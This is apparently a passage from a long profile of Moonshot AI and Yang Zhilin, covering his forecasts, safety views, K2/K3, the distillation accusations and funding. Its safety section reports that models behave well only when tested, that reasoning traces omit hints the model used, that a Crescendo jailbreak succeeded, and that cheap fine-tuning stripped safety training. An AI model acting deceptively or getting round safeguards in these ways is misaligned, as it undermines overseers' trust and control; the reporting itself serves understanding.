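K2's pre-training used about a thirtieth of the computation Yang had forecast. This excludes reinforcement learning, but Moonshot would have had to use more than 30 times as much computation on that as on pre-training to close the gap. K3 probably fell short too, since reaching the forecast would have taken ten times as many tokens as K2 used.

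Lack of money doesn't fully explain the miss. An H100 GPU performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If training uses 40% of that, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million GPU-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour, less than Moonshot had just raised. But the job would have occupied 10,000 GPUs for almost ten months, and US export rules barred the sale of H100s to China. Yang had told Zhang that GPUs would not be a major bottleneck for at least one to two years.

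Yang's next forecast was that by 2025 or 2026 most of a model's computation would go into data the model itself had generated. In ChinaTalk's translation, a lab might spend ten times as much on generating the data as on training with it. That ratio is demanding. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter and training on it takes about 6, so a lab would have to generate 30 tokens for each one it kept. (Generation uses chips less efficiently, so the ratio in money would be easier to reach.)

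Published figures from 2025 show movement in this direction but no majority. DeepSeek reported that post-training for its V3.2 model, mostly reinforcement learning, used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 showed the two using about the same amount. Rewritten text in the pre-training data, like K2's, would raise the share. The forecast may have come true at some lab in 2026, but it was too early for the models with published figures.

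Yang expected a unified world model, and AI that improves without human data, in two to three years or possibly sooner, which means by February 2027. Moonshot has made progress on the unified model with Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, which was trained on text and images together and can take in video. But it writes only text, so it falls short of Yang's own standard, because he doubted that a model unable to generate could compress well.

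Self-improvement has gone furthest where a computer can check the result. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model already trained on human text invent its own programming problems and learn from solving them, without further human examples. K2 extends the idea to tasks without a definite answer by letting the model judge its own responses. People wrote many of the standards it applies, so this method also reduces the reliance on human data without ending it.

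Zhang also asked what the world would look like in three years. Yang expected "some degree of AGI" and said AI would be able to do many of the things people were doing at the time, perhaps better. The three years end at the end of February 2027, but by that modest description the forecast has already come true, since AI agents now write software and solve research problems in mathematics. It is harder to judge whether AI meets the usual, stricter definition of AGI. In November 2024, nine months after the forecast, Yang said AGI was still at an early stage.

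### What Yang has said about safety

Yang said much less about safety than about scaling. Overseas Unicorn asked him about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which Anthropic was emphasizing. He called it a matter of trust and said that if a model never or almost never hallucinated, nobody would need an explanation because everything it said would be correct. He added that a model's written reasoning could count as an explanation.

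This is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether to believe a search result. Safety researchers worry instead that a model may give correct answers for bad reasons or behave well only while being tested. Moonshot encountered a mild form of this in its work on k1.5. The team removed problems whose answers the model could guess within eight tries without reasoning, because a correct guess would earn a reward for faulty reasoning.

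A model's written reasoning isn't a dependable explanation of its answer either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

Zhang asked about Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer who has warned about the dangers of AI. Yang said Hinton's concern showed how much confidence Hinton had in the technology's growth, and called him the opposite of LeCun. He did not discuss whether Hinton was right. Asked what he would do to protect humanity if he ran the most successful AGI company, Yang said it was too early to think about because some preconditions were missing, but he was willing to work with others in society and add more safety measures to Moonshot's models.

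In February 2024 Moonshot was small and had no model as good as GPT-4, so Yang's lack of a plan is understandable. But in the same interview he predicted some degree of AGI within three years, which leaves little time to wait for the preconditions. In November 2024 he said AGI would be a great outcome no matter who achieved it.

His tone was a little more cautious by late 2026. A video caption dated 29 November, in 新浪财经's *杨植麟称AI是文明放大器，风险不能说不存在* (2026), quotes him as calling AI an amplifier of human civilization and an enormous lever. The host asks whether it could destroy that civilization, and Yang replies that one cannot say the risk does not exist. The caption, which doesn't name the program, breaks off there, without indicating how large he thinks the risk is or what he would do about it.

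Moonshot has published some safety testing. *Kimi K2* describes automated attacks used to try to get harmful, criminal or private material out of the model, and compares the results with those for models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. K2 refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests but did much worse against Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and moves toward a harmful request over several turns.

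These tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not how much it could help someone build a weapon or whether it would deceive its developers, which are dangers closer to Hinton's concerns. Refusals also offer limited protection once anyone can download the weights. In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

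The issue has grown with Moonshot's models. CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast episode from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes K3 as the largest open-weight model to date. Its guests compare 60 system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's abilities and risks, and discuss a worrying turn toward closed benchmarks, which outsiders cannot inspect. They also argue for third-party evaluation and for monitoring agents while they run, since an agent can do harm through its actions even if everything it writes would pass a refusal test.

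## Making money, the setbacks of 2024–25, and the recovery

Zhu Xiaohu, the investor who put product-market fit first, is a managing partner of the Chinese venture-capital firm GSR Ventures. There is a good case for his view, because a start-up that builds on someone else's model needs little capital, gets feedback from paying customers within months and can switch when a better model appears. A model developer has to pay for each new model before it knows whether anyone wants it.

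Yang, looking ten to twenty years ahead, expected better general models to wipe out such thin applications. These applications also depend on their model suppliers. ChinaTalk's *Kimi* (July 2025) quotes Justin Wong, a Moonshot engineer, who wrote that most agent products were nothing without Anthropic's Claude. He pointed to Windsurf, a coding tool that had just lost access to it. This dependence is less dangerous when several good models are available, so Moonshot's later decision to release its own weights helped companies of the kind Zhu backs.

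Zhu wasn't a disinterested critic. GSR had invested in Recurrent AI, Yang's previous company, and later joined the legal case against him.

### The business plan

In February 2024, Yang planned to sell only to consumers. He told Overseas Unicorn that AGI and the product were both ends in themselves, and that a company that cared too little about users might never reach AGI. His reason was that text from the internet would run short, and he expected improvement from data on users' behavior and preferences to eventually overtake improvement from larger base models. He thought the image generator Midjourney already gained more from its users than its rivals gained from larger models. He admitted that this had not yet happened with language models, because each new base model made most of the user data collected for the last one useless.

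Yang expected revenue from charging for completed tasks and from advertising. Unlike a flat monthly fee, a per-task charge can reflect the value of the work. But it requires a model that can reliably finish the task, and in early 2024 nobody had one for most office work. Until such a model existed, Moonshot had to pay for a free assistant with investors' money.

### Setbacks in 2024

The first bad publicity was a rumor that Yang had made $40 million by selling shares. Yicai Global (2024) reported on 24 April that Moonshot had denied it. The alleged sale would have equalled 4% of the $1 billion the company had raised in February.

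Moonshot then gave up Ohai, an app for chatting with fictional characters, and Noisee, an app that made music videos. Zimubang's *杨植麟即将拿到大结果* (2026), an account by a Chinese business-media outlet, places this after DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, but Yang had already explained the cuts at the k0-math press session in November 2024. According to APPSO's transcript, he said Moonshot had chosen to do fewer things and to keep the smallest team of the leading Chinese model start-ups, because a company running several businesses would lose its advantage over the giants. His main measure of success was retention, the share of users who keep coming back.

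The arbitration had become public days before. According to Caixin Global, five investors in Recurrent AI, including GSR, 5Y Capital and Boyu Capital, filed the case in Hong Kong. They alleged that Yang and his co-founder Zhang Yutao had started raising money for Moonshot before getting the waivers they needed from Recurrent AI's backers. Recurrent AI did receive a stake in Moonshot. Yang has said he was raising money in earnest in February 2023, so the dispute seems to be about what the earlier investors had agreed to by then. The two sides were still negotiating over equity when Caixin Global wrote its profile in 2026.

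Yang's account fits least well with what reporters found about advertising. The analytics firm AppGrowing, which Zimubang cites, put Kimi's spending on online ads at 530 million yuan (about $73 million) in the last quarter of 2024. About 220 million of that was for October alone, more than for the whole previous quarter. ChinaTalk, also using AppGrowing's figures, names Moonshot as the top advertiser among Chinese AI firms that year and mentions users of the video sites Bilibili and Kuaishou complaining about endless Kimi ads. Yang called retention his main measure in the same quarter that Moonshot was buying growth faster than ever. A company can care about retention and still buy growth, but ads bring in new users whether or not the old ones stay.

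The user numbers are also uncertain. Moonshot claimed 36 million monthly users in November 2024, while Zimubang gives 19.4 million for January 2025. The company probably counted visits to its website as well as its app, which would explain at least some of the gap.

### DeepSeek and the end of the advertising

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Its app passed 30 million daily users in less than two weeks with almost no advertising, and had 33.7 million monthly users in January, 1.7 times as many as Kimi. Within two months Kimi had dropped out of the top three Chinese AI apps.

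Yang had warned that better models would wipe out thin products, but model quality can't be the whole explanation for his own product's setback. Moonshot published k1.5 on the same day as DeepSeek's R1, with scores close to those of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek also released R1's weights, so developers everywhere could test and discuss it, while Moonshot did not release k1.5's.

In February 2025 Moonshot stopped most of its advertising on other companies' platforms. Spending fell by more than 70% from the last quarter of 2024, according to Zimubang. Kimi's audience kept shrinking, from more than 20 million monthly users to about 9 million by the end of 2025, according to *Moonshot AI*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. Many of the users Moonshot had paid to attract may have left, though free competitors would have drawn some of them away anyway.

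Moonshot also found it harder to raise money, going 16 months between funding rounds by Zimubang's count. Caixin Global reports that the company abandoned its K1 line and put its resources into K2. According to Zimubang, Moonshot had planned K2 for the first half of 2025 as a reasoning model like DeepSeek's R1, but shifted its focus to coding and agents after DeepSeek released R1 first.

### The reversal on open weights

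In February 2024 Yang told Tencent News that open-source models would not catch up with closed ones soon. He argued that closed projects concentrate talent and capital, and that many open-source contributions had never been tested with a lot of computing power. If he had a leading model, open-sourcing it would "most likely be unreasonable", in ChinaTalk's translation. He thought it was usually laggards that did this, or companies that released a small model to stir things up.

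Seventeen months later, on 11 July 2025, Moonshot released the weights of K2, its best model. ChinaTalk noted that Yang had not said what changed his mind, and he doesn't appear to have given a detailed account since. The clearest explanation comes from Wong, who wrote that the company wanted recognition and that a closed K2 would have received far less attention. He also cited the help of outside developers, who within a day had adapted K2 to run on Apple computers and compressed its parameters to four bits each, work Moonshot had no staff for. Finally, he argued that releasing the weights keeps a company disciplined, because it can't hide a weak model behind product tricks when anyone can run the same weights.

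This is all consistent with what Yang said in 2024. By mid-2025 Moonshot lagged in users and funding, and under his theory a lagging company would open its model. K3 fits the theory less well, because it was one of the strongest models in the world when Moonshot released it in July 2026. But it was still behind the best American models, and Chinese developers had by then learned from DeepSeek that free weights attract customers abroad.

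K3's license may still reflect Yang's old view. It requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Companies that use K3 internally or build it into their own products do not need one. According to Sacra, Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their K3-related revenue, an opening position rather than a signed deal.

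The license matters because few people can run K3 themselves. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB, so storing them alone would require 18 of Nvidia's 80 GB H100s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. Most users therefore have to rent K3 from a hosting company, and the larger hosts need Moonshot's consent.

### K2, K3 and the developers who paid

K2 did well at coding and tool use. The researcher Nathan Lambert called it the best open model by a clear margin. Its design came largely from DeepSeek's V3. The engineer Liu Shaowei wrote that Moonshot had tested many alternatives and found none that truly beat it, so the team kept it with a few changes, such as 384 experts instead of 256.

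Yang had planned to learn from real users, but the team used simulated ones to teach K2 to act as an agent. His colleague Flood Sung explained that the team had a model invent hundreds of scenarios, such as ordering food, then thousands of tools and hundreds of thousands of agents. Other models simulated the tools' responses and played customers with varied personalities. The team scored each attempt against a checklist and kept the good ones as training data.

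Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026 and, Zimubang reports, earned more in the next 20 days than in all of 2025. More than 70% of that revenue came through the API, which lets developers' programs send requests to the model, and many of the customers were abroad. K2.5 suited OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, and reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models. OpenRouter's rankings are better evidence of demand than a benchmark because they measure what developers use, although its customers are a small and price-conscious part of the market. Moonshot released K2.6 in April.

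Moonshot had found the product-market fit Zhu had demanded, and a better model had made it possible, as Yang had expected. But the customers were developers, who were not the customers in Yang's plan, and the pricing also differed from his plan. K3's API costs $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 per million tokens of input already processed and stored, and $15 per million tokens of output. If an agent reads a million tokens for a job, 90% of them from storage, and writes 50,000, the job costs $0.30 + $0.27 + $0.75, or $1.32. The customer pays just as much if the agent fails, and so bears the risk that Moonshot would bear if it charged per task. Consumers and office workers pay for subscriptions, which cost $19 to $199 a month outside China.

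Moonshot introduced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights and a technical report later. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 57 points on its overall index, third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that in blind comparisons by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see). The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* relays Moonshot's claim that the new architecture yields 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of computation, a figure that depends on how one measures intelligence.

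Zimubang reports that K3's price per token is less than half of Fable 5's, while The Decoder describes K3's cost as only slightly lower than that of the Western models. Both can be right if K3 uses more tokens to finish the same job, which would offset some of the saving.

Shares in Moonshot's listed Chinese rivals Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 28% and 16% on the day of the launch, according to Zimubang, and Nvidia briefly lost its place as the world's most valuable company. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) compared the episode to the sell-off that followed R1. Zhipu and MiniMax sell similar models to Moonshot's, so their falls are easy to understand. Nvidia's fall is harder to explain, because K3 needs a great deal of hardware, and demand for K3 soon strained Moonshot's own computing capacity.

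More than 70% of new users after the launch came from outside China. K3 led other Chinese models only briefly. Sacra reports that newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had overtaken it by the autumn. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro in October. API customers can switch models easily, so Moonshot is vulnerable to its competitors' next releases, the same danger Yang once described for thin applications.

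### The distillation accusations

American companies and officials say that Moonshot took a shortcut through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot's share was over 3.4 million exchanges, mostly about agents, tool use and coding, according to the summary *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*.

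If those exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the text used to pre-train K2. That is far too little to build a model from, but plenty to fine-tune one to work well as an agent, which is what Moonshot's customers pay for. Anthropic competes with Moonshot for those customers. Only Anthropic can see its account records, so outsiders can't easily check the numbers.

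On 22 July, six days after K3's launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5 on a large scale and obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a heist. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. The administration did not want to condemn open models in general, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios praising legitimate distillation for contributing to open innovation.

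Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically. He pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and congratulated his company on training a frontier model in 15 days. Outside experts called the charge political and reckless, and added that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

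Xian's dates show that Moonshot did not pre-train K3 on Fable's answers after 1 July. They don't rule out that it used those answers in a short final stage of fine-tuning, and they are irrelevant to the earlier Claude models in Anthropic's February accusation. The copyright point is also limited, because a company can break its supplier's terms of service without infringing copyright.

China's Ministry of Commerce then responded for the government. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, introduces the statement as a flat denial that Chinese companies had distilled American models. According to the introduction, the ministry also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, which is hard to reconcile with the denial.

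In September, Anthropic made a more serious allegation. It said that Chinese labs had passed customers' prompts to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own, exposing sensitive military and government data, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. If so, some customers were paying Moonshot for a competitor's work. In October, The Information reported that outputs of OpenAI's Astra had helped develop K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had not publicly addressed either allegation, according to Sacra.

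### Funding, the listing and LatePost's reports

Investors seem to have given the accusations little weight. Sacra lists these rounds:

| Round | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Mid-2024 | $300 million | $3.3 billion |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
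| October 2026 | not reported | about $50 billion |

CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) reported that annualized revenue, usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, passed $100 million after K2.5. It reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June. Sacra's figures imply about $1 billion in August, or about $83 million for that month. The July valuation was therefore more than 100 times annualized revenue, and the October valuation about 50 times. Moonshot's target for the end of 2026 was $2 billion. Moonshot has published no accounts that would show what serving K3 costs.

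At the end of 2025 LatePost reported that Moonshot had raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion, including $150 million from the lead investor, IDG, and held more than 10 billion yuan in cash. A letter from Yang to his staff, summarized on 31 December by the Chinese technology news site DoNews, gives the same figures for the amount raised and the cash held, which comes close to confirmation of both by the company. The report also reached readers abroad through *Dark Side of the Moon Lands $500M Series C Led by IDG*, an article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted from another site. It credits LatePost but translates Moonshot's Chinese name literally.

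The letter also said that Moonshot was in no hurry to go public. Less than three months later, DoNews carried a report that Moonshot was considering a listing in Hong Kong and had contacted the banks CICC and Goldman Sachs. The plan moved quickly after K3, and in July Moonshot sent its shareholders a resolution on a Hong Kong listing, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Moonshot then denied that it would file in August, according to the headline of 香港商報's *月之暗面否認本月內提交香港IPO申請* (2026).

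On 2 September LatePost reported that Moonshot had confidentially filed its A1, the formal application to list in Hong Kong, that week. When Zimubang asked the company, it neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying it had no news and no response. DoNews' *月之暗面秘密递交港股A1上市申请* gives the reply as "no comment". That week began on Monday 31 August, so the earlier denial may have been true when it was made, even if the filing followed only a day or two later.

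Foreign outlets differed in how they credited the scoop. Osawa, in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, a briefing for The Information, credited LatePost by name. The summary of TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) gives no source beyond the word "reportedly". Reuters also reported the filing that month, which makes LatePost's report more credible if Reuters had its own sources.

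The reported details of Moonshot's listing plans kept changing. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) gave the fundraising target as $3 billion. A week later, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributed the interest in a second listing to Moonshot's need for cash and a crowded queue in Hong Kong. By 6 October, Bloomberg's sources were describing a raise of up to $5 billion and a listing in the first quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026).

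Moonshot first had to change its legal structure because Chinese regulators wanted the listed company to be domestic. The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 November that Moonshot was still closing its Cayman Islands holding company and moving investors' stakes to its main Chinese operating company. Yang owns about 51.8% of Moonshot's domestic entity, according to filings cited by Caixin Global, though the transfer may change that share. Moonshot was still a private company at the start of December 2026.
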